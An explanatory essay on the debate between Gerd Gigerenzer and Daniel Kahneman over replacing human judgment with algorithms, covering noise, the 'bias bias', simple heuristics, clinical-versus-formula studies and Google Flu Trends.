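# Gerd Gigerenzer and the claim that algorithms should replace human judgment

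## What did Kahneman claim about algorithms, and why did Gigerenzer object?

Gerd Gigerenzer is a German psychologist who studies how people make decisions, and director emeritus at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development in Berlin. Since about 1990 he has been a leading critic of Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, the psychologists who started the heuristics-and-biases programme in the early 1970s. The programme traces errors of judgment to mental shortcuts that mislead in predictable ways. Kahneman won the Nobel prize in economics for this work in 2002 and died in 2024. The two sides argued for decades about whether people reason badly, and later they also disagreed about whether algorithms should decide in people's place. An algorithm, in this dispute, is any fixed procedure that turns inputs into a judgment, from a two-line rule to a neural network.

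In September 2017, Kahneman said at a conference on the economics of AI, "You should replace humans by algorithms whenever possible." The remark appeared in print in his *Comment on "Artificial Intelligence and Behavioral Economics"* (2019). Gigerenzer quoted it in a note to his 2022 book *How to Stay Smart in a Smart World* as an example of a view to reject. In the passage, which is reprinted in his *From the Page* (2025), Gigerenzer expresses surprise that "even some influential researchers" hold this view.

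### The older dispute

Kahneman and Tversky held that people seldom calculate probabilities and instead use heuristics, simple rules that ignore part of the information. One heuristic, which they called representativeness, is to judge how likely something is by how well it fits a stereotype. They granted that heuristics usually serve people well, but their experiments concentrated on the failures, and they counted any answer that broke a rule of logic or probability as a failure.

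The best-known example is the Linda problem of 1983. Participants read a description of a woman called Linda that suggests she is a feminist but gives no hint that she is a bank teller. They are then asked whether it is more probable that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. Most people choose the second, which cannot be more probable because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. In general, P(A and B) can never exceed P(A).

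Gigerenzer attributes the error to the wording of the question. *The rationality wars* (Gigerenzer, 2024), his personal history of the dispute, points out that "probable", when applied to a single person, can mean "plausible" or "supported by the evidence". He instead asks how many of 100 people like Linda are bank tellers, and how many are bank tellers and active in the feminist movement. With this wording, the error largely disappears. Overconfidence also shrinks when experimenters ask people how many of the last ten questions they got right, instead of how sure they are about one of them.

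A defender of Kahneman can reply that questions outside the laboratory are rarely worded in frequencies, so people who need that wording will keep making the mistake. Gigerenzer argues instead for teaching people to restate the question. He has taught about 1,000 gynaecologists, and roughly 80% of them could not say at first what a positive mammogram meant for a woman's chance of having breast cancer. After an hour's lesson, almost all of them could. This shows that a better format can quickly correct a misunderstanding, but not that doctors will use the format unprompted on a busy ward.

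The quarrel became public in 1990, when Gigerenzer spoke in Tversky's own department at Stanford and then, at Kahneman's invitation, twice at Berkeley. In 1996 Kahneman and Tversky answered him in *Psychological Review*. They defended their use of probability theory as the standard and called his refusal to impose it on everyone "normative agnosticism". Gigerenzer replied in the same journal that their norms were too narrow and their heuristics too vague, because a label such as representativeness doesn't specify when people will use the shortcut or what steps it involves. Kahneman and Tversky thought it "unwise" to demand models that specific as the main way to make progress. This account is Gigerenzer's, and he admits he writes as a party to the dispute. Kahneman left little account of his own. Collins, in *Kahneman's optimistic view of the mind*, searched Kahneman's 2011 bestseller, *Thinking,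 Fast and Slow*, and found Gigerenzer in five notes and the index, but not in the main text.

Gigerenzer's own theory starts from Herbert Simon, who compared rational behaviour to a pair of scissors, with the mind as one blade and the environment as the other. Simon argued that nobody can explain the behaviour by studying only one of them. Gigerenzer therefore uses a standard he calls ecological rationality, under which a way of deciding is rational if it works in the environment where people use it, whether or not it obeys a rule of logic.

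Gigerenzer also draws on the economist Frank Knight's 1921 distinction between risk and uncertainty. Roulette is an example of risk, because a player knows all the possible outcomes and their probabilities and can calculate the best choice. When a firm launches a new product, it faces uncertainty. Some outcomes are impossible to foresee, so nobody can list them all or give them probabilities that add up to one. Leonard Savage, who gave expected-utility theory its axioms, thought it "ridiculous" to apply the theory under uncertainty. Gigerenzer holds that a simple heuristic can predict better than an elaborate calculation in such cases. He uses the term "bias bias" for the habit of seeing systematic error in people where there is none.

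### Kahneman's argument from noise

Despite this history, Kahneman's 2017 argument for algorithms was about noise in human judgment rather than bias. He told the conference that most human errors "are better viewed as random noise", and he accepted some of the blame for people thinking of bias first. A year later, in *Daniel Kahneman on Cutting Through the Noise* (2018), he told Tyler Cowen, "I really don't think of bias that much."

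Noise is unwanted scatter in judgments of the same case, whether between people or in one person at different times. Kahneman found it at an insurance company, where he gave many underwriters the same cases and asked each to set a premium. He described the result to Sara Frueh in *Try to Design an Approach to Making a Judgment* (2022). The executives expected two underwriters to differ by about 10%, but the difference was closer to 50%, and nobody at the company had noticed.

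People also judge the same case differently at different times. Behavioral Scientist's *Simple Heuristics That Make Algorithms Smart* reports that nine radiologists who judged the same gastric ulcers twice contradicted their first judgment about 20% of the time. Experience may not help much. Knowledge at Wharton quotes Kahneman as saying that in his experiments "experienced professionals were as variable as novices".

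Scatter, or noise, makes judgments less accurate, whatever else is wrong with them. A fixed rule has no scatter because it always returns the same answer for the same inputs. This is why, according to Kahneman, even an algorithm that "does not do very well" can beat people just by removing the noise.

As evidence, he offered what he called an "interesting tidbit" from the literature on prediction. A simple equation that imitates a clinician's past judgments will predict the outcome better than the clinician does. *Man Versus Model of Man* (Goldberg, 1970) is a classic demonstration. The data came from Paul Meehl, the psychologist whose 1954 book had compared clinicians with statistical formulas. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists had rated 861 psychiatric patients from least to most psychotic, using only each patient's 11 scores on a personality questionnaire, the MMPI. The ratings could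 be checked against the patients' actual diagnoses, psychotic or neurotic.

For each psychologist, Goldberg computed a formula, a weighted sum of the scores, that reproduced the psychologist's ratings as closely as possible. He did not use the diagnoses to set the weights, yet 86% of the formulas matched the diagnoses better than the psychologists they were modeled on. When he built each formula from a tenth of the cases and tested it on the rest, the formulas still did better than the psychologists 72% of the time.

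How can a copy beat its original? Goldberg's answer is that a clinician "has his days". Boredom, fatigue and distraction make the same profile look different on Tuesday, and a formula keeps the clinician's general policy while dropping the bad days. It also drops something of value, namely any real insight that doesn't fit a weighted sum, such as the knowledge that one score matters only when another is high. Goldberg put both effects into one equation for the formula's advantage over the person:

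advantage = G·Rₑ·(1 − Rₛ) − C·√(1 − Rₑ²)·√(1 − Rₛ²)

Here Rₑ measures how well the best possible weighted sum predicts the diagnoses, and Rₛ how well a weighted sum predicts the psychologist's ratings. G measures how closely those two weighted sums agree. C measures whether the psychologist's departures from the formula help predict what the best weighted sum misses. With Goldberg's averages, the first term is 0.68 × 0.46 × 0.23, or about 0.072, and the second is 0.08 × 0.89 × 0.64, or about 0.046. The difference is 0.026, close to the 0.028 that Goldberg measured directly.

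The finding is real but rather small. The typical psychologist's ratings had a correlation of 0.28 with the diagnoses, compared with 0.31 for the typical formula. The formula gained accuracy by being consistent, but lost more than half of that gain by discarding the psychologists' insight. The comparison also favored the formula, because the psychologists saw only 11 numbers and never met a patient.

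Goldberg also found in the same data that the average of all 29 psychologists' ratings correlated 0.35 with the diagnoses, which was better than the typical formula. Modelling that average brought no further gain. Goldberg concluded that pooling judges may generally improve accuracy more than modelling them, but pooling takes more work because every psychologist has to judge every case.

### The error equation

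Kahneman gave the argument its general form in *Noise: A Flaw in Human Judgment* (2021), written with Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein. An extract, Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein's *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, opens at a shooting arcade. A biased team's shots land close together but away from the bull's-eye. A noisy team's shots land all over the target. The book combines the two faults in a standard formula:

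mean squared error = bias² + noise²

Bias is the average error, and noise is the standard deviation of the errors around that average. Each error equals the average error plus a deviation. Squaring this sum and averaging over all the errors gives the formula, because the deviations add up to zero and the cross term vanishes. In a review of *Noise* for the Los Angeles Review of Books, the data scientist Vasant Dhar compares the formula to Pythagoras's theorem, with bias and noise as the two short sides of a right triangle.

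Some invented numbers show what follows for automation.

| Who judges | Bias | Noise | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 4 | 10 | 16 + 100 = 116 |
| A fixed rule | 8 | 0 | 64 + 0 = 64 |
| The same rule after the world has changed | 12 | 0 | 144 + 0 = 144 |
| The average of four independent people | 4 | 5 | 16 + 25 = 41 |

The rule has twice the person's bias but a much lower total error, 64 compared with 116. This is Kahneman's case for the mediocre algorithm, and the arithmetic is sound. However, the person does better once the rule's bias exceeds about 10.8, the square root of 116.

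Gigerenzer's distinction between risk and uncertainty matters here. If the world changes in a way nobody foresaw, a rule that suited the old world may drift to a bias of 12. Its error is then 144, which is worse than people's 116. But people's error stays at 116 only if they notice the change and adjust. If the change raises their bias from 4 to 7, their error is 49 + 100 = 149, and the rule is still slightly better. Uncertainty therefore favours people only if they adapt better than the rule does, and we need evidence to know whether they do.

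The last row weakens the case for replacing people with algorithms "whenever possible". Averaging four independent judgments leaves the bias unchanged and divides the squared noise by four, from 100 to 25. The result is more accurate than the rule, and people still make the judgments. This depends on the judgments being independent. If the four people's errors correlate at 0.5, perhaps because they discussed the case first, the squared noise falls only to 62.5. Adding the squared bias brings their total to 78.5, which is worse than the rule's.

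Another doubt is whether a rule always has zero noise. *Shutting Out Noise and Understanding Artificial Intelligence*, a notice in the Michigan Law Review, objects that *Noise* treats machine learning as if it were ordinary rule-following. A programmer writes an ordinary rule by hand, but a machine-learning system derives its rule from examples, often examples of human judgment, and can learn the scatter in them along with the pattern. One can call the resulting model noisy, or call it consistent and count the learned quirks as extra bias. On the second description, the reduction in noise comes with more bias, so it is unsafe to assume that removing noise leaves bias unchanged. The objection has little force against a simple formula like Goldberg's but much more against a complex model. Systems that give varying answers to the same question, as language models can, raise a further problem.

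### What *Noise* recommends

The book is more cautious than the 2017 remark. Several chapters argue that mechanical rules, from simple ones to AI, tend to beat human judges, but the practical advice is mostly for organisations that will keep using people. The recommended first step is a "noise audit", in which several professionals judge the same cases separately so that managers can see how far they differ. The next is "decision hygiene", procedures meant to reduce scatter in judgments without first identifying the particular errors that scatter would cause.

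Kahneman's main example in the interview with Frueh was the job interview. In a structured interview, the interviewer rates each quality separately and forms an overall judgment only at the end. Structured interviews don't predict success at work very well, but they do better than unstructured ones. Kahneman wanted organisations to make other decisions the same way, treating each option like a candidate. He acknowledged that "a fair amount of that is speculative". He told Tim Adams, in *Daniel Kahneman* (2021), that some of the book's proposals, including checklists, were "largely untested".

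The three authors say that algorithms are not a universal substitute for human judgment. They acknowledge that an algorithm can discriminate by race or sex, though they think careful design could in principle prevent it. Dhar found this position too timid. He thought that denying a "universal" substitute was a straw man, and that the useful question is under what conditions a machine should take over, which the book leaves open.

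Kahneman's statements from these years vary with the question. He told Frueh that algorithms have major advantages "when they're feasible", because they are free of noise and their faults are easier to find and correct than people's. He told Adams that uniformity is needed "in well-defined tasks", a qualification Gigerenzer could also have made. In the same conversation he forecast that AI would win against human intelligence and added, "It's not even close." The advice is about what organisations should do now and the forecast is about where the technology is heading, so the two are compatible, but the forecast alone gives a poor idea of the book.

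Gigerenzer is not known to have criticised *Noise* by name in writing. His documented criticism is of the 2017 remark, and his 2024 history of the dispute does not cite the book.

### "Technological paternalism"

Gigerenzer opposes what he calls "technological paternalism", or "government by algorithms". He argues that it grows out of the belief that every social problem is a bug that needs a technical fix. Companies and governments record what people do and expect them to trust that the records will make the world better. He cites Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who hoped that users would one day ask Google what job to take. He presents Kahneman as an expert who makes this outlook respectable. Gigerenzer finds it odd that "the message is never that people need to become smarter as well".

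This reading of Kahneman is partly fair. The passage and its note give his conclusion but omit his reason, which was noise. They also omit his second piece of advice from the same talk, that where an algorithm cannot replace people, they should "simulate an algorithm" by judging in a more regular and disciplined way. So Kahneman did recommend improving human judgment, but he doubted that individuals could improve much on their own and put his faith in organisations. Gigerenzer, with his gynaecologists in mind, thinks education can do a great deal. In the Behavioral Scientist interview *Staying Smart in a Smart World*, he called his alternative "boosting", which means giving people the skills to make informed choices themselves instead of steering them.

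The charge of paternalism also fits one part of the 2017 remarks much better than the rest. Kahneman imagined a program that watches a person's choices and then makes better ones for them, because it is free of noise. Insurance premiums and diagnoses have right answers, but it is much less clear that a person's own choices do. Someone who chooses differently on two days may have made a mistake, changed their mind, or wanted variety, and a program that removes the difference decides for them which it was. Gigerenzer's appeal to personal control has real weight here. It has very little in insurance underwriting, where customers gain no freedom from having their premium depend on which underwriter handles the file.

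Gigerenzer does not defend every hunch. In *The Intelligence of Intuition* (2023), he describes intuition as a feeling based on long experience, and says that learning from experience requires feedback. Kahneman told Frueh that underwriters never find out whether they set the right premium, yet grow more confident over the years. By Gigerenzer's test, their intuition deserves little trust. The two men also agreed that people often judge best with only a little information. Kahneman thought this was because people give the extra details the wrong weight, while Gigerenzer argues that ignoring information can be the better method for both people and computers.

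The remaining disagreement is about facts. Gigerenzer told Behavioral Scientist that algorithms excel in stable, well-defined situations such as chess but do badly at predicting human behaviour, a claim he calls the stable-world principle. He gave criminal justice as one example, advising courts to keep their "fingers off these recidivism algorithms", which estimate whether a defendant will offend again, and to train the experts instead. Kahneman found the noise in criminal sentencing more shocking than any other he had come across. They could both be right, since judges in the same courthouse may disagree wildly while the available algorithm forecasts badly. The choice between the judges and the algorithm would then depend on how large each error is.

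## What is the "bias bias", and does it weaken the case for automation?

Gigerenzer uses the phrase "bias bias" for two errors, one that psychologists make about people and one that researchers make about statistical models. *The Bias Bias in Behavioral Economics* (Gigerenzer, 2018) describes the error about people as the tendency to see systematic bias where "there is only unsystematic error or no verifiable error at all". A bias means that the average judgment differs from the true value or from some norm. A researcher can therefore see a bias that isn't there by choosing the wrong norm, or by mistaking random error for consistent error in one direction. The paper gives a well-known example of each mistake.

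### Coin tosses and birth orders

Most people think that tossing a coin three times is more likely to give heads-heads-tails (HHT) than three heads (HHH). Kahneman and Tversky called this a fallacy, because each sequence has a one in eight chance with a fair coin. They attributed it to representativeness, meaning that people judge HHT more likely because it looks more typical of a fair coin.

Gigerenzer changes the situation slightly. John tosses a coin four times, and the question is whether he is more likely to see HHH or HHT somewhere in the run. Of the 16 equally likely sequences, four contain HHT (HHHT, HHTH, HHTT and THHT) and only three contain HHH (HHHH, HHHT and THHH), so the popular intuition is right. Each string occurs four times across the 16 sequences, but HHH occurs twice in HHHH, so fewer sequences contain it. HHT cannot overlap with itself, so its four occurrences are in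 four different sequences.

Longer sequences of tosses show the same effect. In 20 tosses, the chance of seeing at least one HHHH is about 50%, compared with about 75% for HHHT. In general, when the two strings have length k and the coin is tossed n times, the string ending in tails is more likely to appear whenever k < n < ∞. When k = n, the two strings are equally likely and the intuition is wrong, so Gigerenzer accepts that the gambler's fallacy of expecting tails after three heads is a real error.

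By Gigerenzer's own rule, most participants answered Kahneman and Tversky's 1972 question wrongly. Leong, Müller-Trede and McKenzie (2022), in *Is it a judgment of representativeness?*, reprint the question. Participants read about a survey of all the families with six children in a city. In 72 families the exact order of births was GBGBBG, and participants had to estimate how many families had the order BGBBBB. Each order covers all six births, so k and n are both six, and the two orders are equally likely if boys and girls are. Yet 75 of the 92 participants gave a number below 72.

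The 1972 participants got the probabilities wrong, but they may still have had a good reason for their answer, though not the one he gives. Leong and colleagues put the question to 388 students and reversed it for half of them, so that the 72 families had the less random-looking order. With the original wording, about 72% of students judged the less random-looking order to be rarer. With the reversed wording, only 17% did, and 57% judged it to be more common. A version with marbles produced much the same pattern, although neither red nor blue is more typical of an unknown collection. The students seem to have assumed, reasonably, that a speaker uses the more common thing as the point of comparison. When other students had to fill in the opening statement themselves, about nine in ten chose whichever order they knew to be more common.

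Gigerenzer goes further and credits people with an "astonishingly fine-tuned sensitivity" to the statistics of short runs, but the evidence is against him. Reimers, Donkin and Le Pelley (2018), in *Perceptions of randomness in binary sequences*, asked people to rate how likely every possible string of four, five and six tosses was to occur. The ratings followed how balanced and irregular a string looked more closely than they followed the real odds. Two more experiments, which rewarded correct choices, gave similar results. People can thus be right about HHT while using the shortcut that Kahneman and Tversky described. Hahn and Warren, who worked out the odds for short runs, made a more modest claim. In *Why three heads are a better bet than four* (2010), they say they had argued only that the gambler's fallacy was "less gross an error than it might at first appear".

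The same arithmetic gives Gigerenzer a stronger case in basketball. In 1985 Thomas Gilovich, Robert Vallone and Tversky studied 26 Cornell players who each took 100 shots. After three hits in a row, almost all the players were about as likely to miss as to hit, so the researchers called the "hot hand" an illusion. But they used the wrong benchmark. In a short series of 50-50 shots, the share of hits after a streak is, on average, below half. Coin tosses show why. Of the 16 possible sequences of four tosses, six have at least one toss that follows two heads. Among the tosses that follow two heads, the share of heads is 1 in HHHH and THHH, ½ in HHHT, and 0 in the other three sequences. The average is 2.5/6, or about 0.42, so a player who hits half the time after a streak is beating chance. When Joshua Miller and Adam Sanjurjo corrected for this, they found that a streak raised performance by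 11 percentage points, so the coaches had been right to believe in the hot hand.

### Causes of death

Random scatter can also look like bias. In 1978 Sarah Lichtenstein and colleagues asked 39 students to estimate how many Americans die each year from each of 41 causes. The students generally overestimated rare causes and underestimated common ones. Some psychologists reasoned that talk about a rare danger makes it easier to imagine, so it seems more frequent. The finding became a standard reason to doubt the public's competence on questions such as nuclear power.

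Gigerenzer attributes the pattern to regression toward the mean, which Francis Galton discovered in the 1880s. On average, the sons of short fathers were taller than their fathers, but the fathers of short sons were also taller than their sons. Neither fact means that heights were converging. Whenever two measures are imperfectly correlated, a case that is extreme on one tends to be less extreme on the other.

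The same data can make people seem to overestimate or underestimate rare causes of death, depending on whether we predict the estimates from the real figures or the real figures from the estimates. Suppose the correlation between real and estimated deaths is 0.8. A straight-line prediction then multiplies the distance from the average by 0.8, with both measures in standard deviations. If a cause's real figure is two standard deviations below average, its predicted estimate is only 1.6 below, so people seem to overestimate rare causes. If people's estimate for a cause is two standard deviations below average, the predicted real figure is only 1.6 below, so people seem to underestimate rare causes.

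Ralph Hertwig and colleagues repeated the study with 45 people in 2005. Their graph showed the original pattern when they predicted people's estimates from the actual numbers of deaths, but the pattern reversed when they predicted the actual numbers from the estimates. Causes that people estimated at 10 to 100 deaths a year actually killed about 50 to 500.

This is a good objection to the general claim that people overestimate small risks and underestimate large ones, but it does not show that they are unbiased about any particular risk. Each point on the original graph is an average over all 39 students, which cancels much of the scatter between individuals. If the group's average for botulism is still too high, the group is biased about botulism by Gigerenzer's own definition, and this matters to anyone who uses public opinion to set the budget for preventing it.

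### The link to trust in algorithms

The 2018 paper mainly criticizes "nudging", in which governments steer people's choices to protect them from their own errors. Automation comes up when Gigerenzer asks why researchers would see too much bias. He suggests both an academic and a commercial motive. The academic motive is that a field devoted to deviations from rationality depends on finding them. As an example of the commercial motive, Exxon quietly funded research that questioned jurors' competence after a jury awarded $5.3 billion to victims of the Exxon Valdez oil spill, and then used that research in its appeal.

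Gigerenzer also suggests that talk of bias serves to "promote trust in abstract logic, algorithms, and predictive analytics" and distrust of human intuition and expertise. He thinks this is more likely an unintended consequence than a motive. He mentions COMPAS, which American courts use to predict reoffending, as an algorithm that went unquestioned for too long. He also quotes the jacket of Michael Lewis's book about Kahneman and Tversky, where they get more credit than anybody for "the powerful trend to mistrust human intuition and defer to algorithms".

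The paper gives little evidence that bias research caused the trend. The book jacket is advertising, and the COMPAS example doesn't show that courts bought the program because they had read about biases. Still, someone who has read a long list of human failings could easily conclude that a machine should decide instead.

### Bias and variance in models

The phrase had a different meaning in Brighton and Gigerenzer (2015), in *The bias bias*. There it refers to people who build or choose prediction models and care about a model's bias while neglecting its variance. The paper uses a standard equation from statistics:

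prediction error = bias² + variance + irreducible error

Fitting the same kind of model to many different samples from the same population produces a set of fitted models. Bias is the gap between their average and the truth, and variance measures how much they differ from one another. Irreducible error is randomness that no model can predict.

A flexible model can follow complicated patterns, which lowers its bias, but it can also fit chance variation in its sample, which raises its variance. Brighton and Gigerenzer show the effect with London's daily temperatures in 2000. They drew 50 days at random, fitted curves of increasing complexity to them, and repeated this 5,000 times. More complex curves matched the 50 days better. But as complexity increased, the error on the remaining days first fell and then rose, and it was lowest for fairly simple curves.

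The equation resembles the one in *Noise*, but variance differs from noise. A fitted model may give the same answer to the same case every time, and so have no noise, but a different sample would have produced a different model. In Kahneman's equation, errors that a model learns from the chance makeup of its sample are part of bias, so a perfectly consistent model can still have high variance.

Gigerenzer's favourite low-variance method is a heuristic called take-the-best. It answers questions such as which of two German cities has more inhabitants, using yes-or-no cues such as whether a city has a university, an airport or a top-flight football team. It has three steps:

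1. Check the cues in order of validity. A cue's validity is the share of correct answers it gives in the pairs where it distinguishes the two options.
2. Stop at the first cue that one city has and the other lacks.
3. Choose the city that this cue favours, and ignore all the other cues.

If no cue distinguishes the cities, take-the-best guesses. In *Homo Heuristicus*, Gigerenzer and Brighton compare it with multiple regression, which gives every cue a weight and adds them up. They used 20 data sets, with questions such as which of two Chicago high schools has the higher dropout rate. Regression fit the known data better, but take-the-best was more accurate on average on new data. It also looked up 2.4 cues per decision, compared with 7.7 for regression.

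A rule's length does not fully explain how well it predicts. Brighton and Gigerenzer compared take-the-best with a "greedy" version that has the same form and number of parameters. After choosing each cue, the greedy version recalculates the validity of the remaining cues, using only the pairs that the earlier cues left undecided. Fewer pairs remain after each cue, so the estimates become less reliable. The greedy version predicts German city sizes less accurately than take-the-best, even though it fits the known data better. However, it beat take-the-best by a wide margin in an artificial environment built to have a different structure.

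Complexity also doesn't always raise variance. Combining the forecasts of several models makes the system more complex but can make its predictions more stable. Larger samples reduce variance too, so the advantage of a simple rule should shrink as data accumulate. Brighton himself has since resisted the broad version of the argument, writing in an exchange (Brighton and Fenton-O’Creevy, 2019) that he was "not entirely convinced by general claims" about the benefits of simple models, because those benefits depend on the problem and on the complex models they compete with.

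An example from retailing illustrates both meanings of "bias bias". Managers often class a customer as inactive after nine months without a purchase, and ignore everything else they know about the customer. Gigerenzer (2016), in *Taking Heuristics Seriously*, imagines a psychologist adding this "hiatus fallacy" to the list of human biases. Yet at a clothing retailer the rule classified 83% of customers correctly, against 75% for a complex statistical model. The rule has no variance because the nine months are fixed in advance. An observer who overlooks variance will mistake the managers' sensible rule for a cognitive bias.

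### Does the argument count against automation?

Even if the 2018 critique is entirely right and people have no bias at all, they could still judge worse than an algorithm. In the earlier invented example, removing all of the person's bias lowers their error only from 116 to 100, while the fixed rule's error is 64. Only a direct comparison on the same cases can show whether the person or the algorithm predicts better.

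The causes-of-death study partly supports Kahneman. Gigerenzer concludes that people estimate frequencies fairly accurately on average but that "unsystematic error can be large". The students also differed widely from one another about the same cause of death, which is what Kahneman meant by noise. An estimate is no more accurate because its error is scatter rather than bias. But pooling people's judgments would reduce the scatter without an algorithm, so the study supports Kahneman's claim that human judgment is noisy more than his case for using algorithms.

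Gigerenzer also argues that the alleged biases do little harm. He and two colleagues reviewed over 100 studies of people with circular preferences, who choose A over B, B over C, and C over A. In theory a swindler could take all their money by trading with them in circles, but none of the studies showed this happening. However, the case for algorithms is about accuracy, and even a doctor whose preferences are perfectly consistent can misread a scan.

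The 2015 argument has more force against complex models, but the alternative it supports is usually another algorithm. Once someone writes down the steps of take-the-best, a clerk or a computer can carry them out, as a computer did for the 20 data sets. Jason Collins made this point in Behavioral Scientist, writing that simple models seem to work better outside people's heads, when they are "implemented in a consistent way". In a note that Collins quotes, Kahneman accepted that simulations show such heuristics could work in some real situations, but called the evidence that people actually use them "thin and contested". When take-the-best beats regression, the result favors human judgment only if people reason that way and do so reliably.

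Gigerenzer could answer with ecological rationality. No heuristic works everywhere, so part of the skill is choosing one that suits the situation and dropping it when the situation changes. With a written rule, someone has to make those choices. But choosing a rule is also a judgment, and people may do it inconsistently. Collins leaves open whether heuristics in people's heads beat mechanical rules in unstable conditions. Testing this would require comparing people who can switch rules with a computer that keeps to one.

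The critique does remove a common motive for automation. Biases found in psychology experiments are a poor reason to replace an expert, because some are artefacts and training can correct other errors. In one study Gigerenzer cites, a two-hour course raised students' share of correct answers to problems like the mammogram question from 10% to 90%, and they did as well three months later. An employer can therefore try training before replacing anyone.

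It also shifts the burden of proof onto complex models. Anyone who proposes one should test it on cases that weren't used to build it and show that it does better than both a simple rule and the people now doing the job. A vendor who reports only how well a model fits past data hasn't shown this. The test cases should also be typical. Psychologists once found people overconfident partly because the studies used trick questions, such as whether New York or Rome lies further south (New York does). With randomly chosen questions, the gap between average confidence and accuracy practically vanished. Testing experts on cases chosen because the usual cues mislead would be just as unfair.

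## Who did better in past contests between people, simple rules and complex algorithms?

Gigerenzer's answer is the stable-world principle, which holds that complex algorithms work best in "well-defined, stable situations" with plenty of data, and that human intelligence evolved to cope with uncertainty, whether data are plentiful or scarce. In *Psychological AI*, Gigerenzer (2023) uses the principle to explain why computers beat the best chess players while big data failed to predict the 2008 financial crisis or Donald Trump's victory in 2016.

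To test the first half, researchers have to compare a complex algorithm with a simple one on a problem that changes, and to test the second they have to include people. The principle also needs a way to tell in advance which problems are stable. Otherwise, any success of a complex model could count as proof that its problem was stable. Gigerenzer does commit to examples, counting board games and routine industrial tasks as stable, and flu, crime and human behaviour in general as unstable.

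### Clinicians against formulas

The longest-running contest is between experts and formulas that use some or all of the same information. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) traces it to a 1928 study of 3,000 Illinois parolees. A sociologist named Burgess took 21 facts about each man, such as his age and previous offences, and counted how many were favourable. Three prison psychiatrists also made predictions. They were slightly better than the count at predicting who would succeed on parole but much worse at predicting who would fail, and they left many cases undecided.

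In a 1943 study, college counsellors predicted freshmen's grades after interviewing each student and looking through a thick file on them. An equation using only high-school record and an aptitude score predicted women's grades about as well as the counsellors did, and men's grades better.

Paul Meehl's 1954 book covered about 20 such studies. He scored one for the clinicians, but after later critics corrected its statistics, the formula had done at least as well as the experts in every study. The standard later review, *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), combined 136 studies of health and behaviour. Formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, formulas did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, and experts in 6% to 16%. An earlier report of the same analysis, by Grove and Meehl, lists 64 wins for formulas,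 64 ties and 8 wins for experts. A win required a clear margin, such as 60% correct against 50%.

Experts had at least as much information as the formula in every study, and usually more. Their experience made little difference. They did worse relative to the formula when the information included an interview. *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (2006), which covered 67 studies of mental-health predictions, also found statistical methods somewhat more accurate.

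This record fits poorly with the second half of Gigerenzer's principle. Many of the studies concerned parole violations, violence or success at work, which are kinds of human behaviour he calls unstable, and the experts seldom beat the formulas. The studies provide much less evidence about complex algorithms, because most of the formulas were simple enough to work out by hand. Grove and Meehl found that formulas with a separate weight for each fact did better than plain counts like Burgess's, though they expected the advantage to be small.

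Gigerenzer could reply that a problem can be hard to predict without being unstable. Nobody knows what a particular parolee will do, but young men with long records may reoffend at much the same rate for decades. Collins pointed out in Behavioral Scientist that most of these contests took place in stable environments, where nothing happened to make the formula less accurate, and this is a fair limit on the evidence. But the distinction also means that Gigerenzer can't treat crime as unstable merely because individual crimes are hard to foresee.

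### Google Flu Trends against last week's count

Gigerenzer's favourite example is a contest with no human judge. In 2008 Google announced that it could track flu in the United States from people's Google searches. Its engineers went through 50 million search terms, tested 450 million models and chose a secret formula with 45 terms. The formula estimated the share of doctor visits that were for flu, with a delay of about a day. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, published the official figure for each week on the following Friday.

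Flu Trends did well at first. Its estimates for 2007–08 had a correlation of 0.97 with the official figures, although estimates can correlate perfectly with outcomes and still be far off, as forecasts of 2, 3, 4 and 5 do with outcomes of 12, 13, 14 and 15. Then swine flu broke out in the spring of 2009. The formula was based on years in which flu peaked in winter, and for months it underestimated the number of visits. Google then increased the number of search terms to about 160. Between August 2011 and September 2013, the new version's estimates were too high in 100 out of 108 weeks, possibly because news reports led healthy people to search for flu. Google shut the service down in 2015, after two more updates.

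In *Transparent modeling of influenza incidence* (2022), Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues, including Gigerenzer, tested the simplest alternative to Google Flu Trends they could think of. Their recency rule predicts that this week's share of flu visits will equal last week's official figure. From March 2007 to August 2015, its average error was 0.20 percentage points, compared with 0.38 for Flu Trends. Relative to the true figure, the average errors were 9% and 20%. Predicting zero flu every week would have given an average error of 1.8 points.

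The contest slightly favored the rule. The rule starts from an official count, and Flu Trends was meant to give an estimate before that count came out. The main test also gave the rule revised CDC figures that a forecaster would not have had at the time. When Katsikopoulos and colleagues used the first-released figures instead, the rule still did better, with an error of 0.27 against 0.42 for Flu Trends. A regression on the same weekly count, with two fitted numbers, did slightly better than the rule, with an error of 0.24.

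Jennifer Castle, in *Commentary on “Transparent modelling of influenza incidence”*, accepts that forecasters should test complex models against simple ones, but she doubts that simplicity itself makes forecasts more accurate. She thinks the important quality is adaptability. One of the original results supports her. Katsikopoulos and colleagues also tried predicting each week from the same week a year earlier. That rule uses a single number too, but its error was 0.73 points, nearly twice that of Flu Trends.

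Some simple algebra shows when the latest figure is worth trusting. Suppose each week's figure is a constant level plus independent noise with variance σ². A forecaster who knows the level and always predicts it has a mean squared error of σ². The recency rule has an error of 2σ², because it adds last week's noise to this week's. Now suppose the level shifts by δ and nobody notices:

- error from predicting the old level = σ² + δ²
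- error from repeating last week's figure = 2σ², after one bad week

The recency rule is therefore better when δ² is greater than σ², that is, when the shift is larger than the typical weekly noise, and worse when nothing shifts.

Gigerenzer makes the same point with an example about a crocodile. If, among hundreds of children, one has had an accident swimming in the river and a dozen have fallen out of trees, the river looks safer than the trees. But if a neighbour reports that a crocodile ate her child there yesterday, a sensible parent ignores the long-run figures.

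### Later flu forecasts

Search data could still help estimate flu levels, despite the failure of Flu Trends. In *Accurate estimation of influenza epidemics using Google search data via ARGO* (2015), Shihao Yang, Mauricio Santillana and Samuel Kou presented ARGO, a model that combines Google searches with recent CDC counts. They re-estimated its weights every week from the latest two years of data. ARGO was more accurate than both Flu Trends and a forecast that repeated the latest count. It is more complex than the recency rule but adapts quickly, which fits Castle's explanation.

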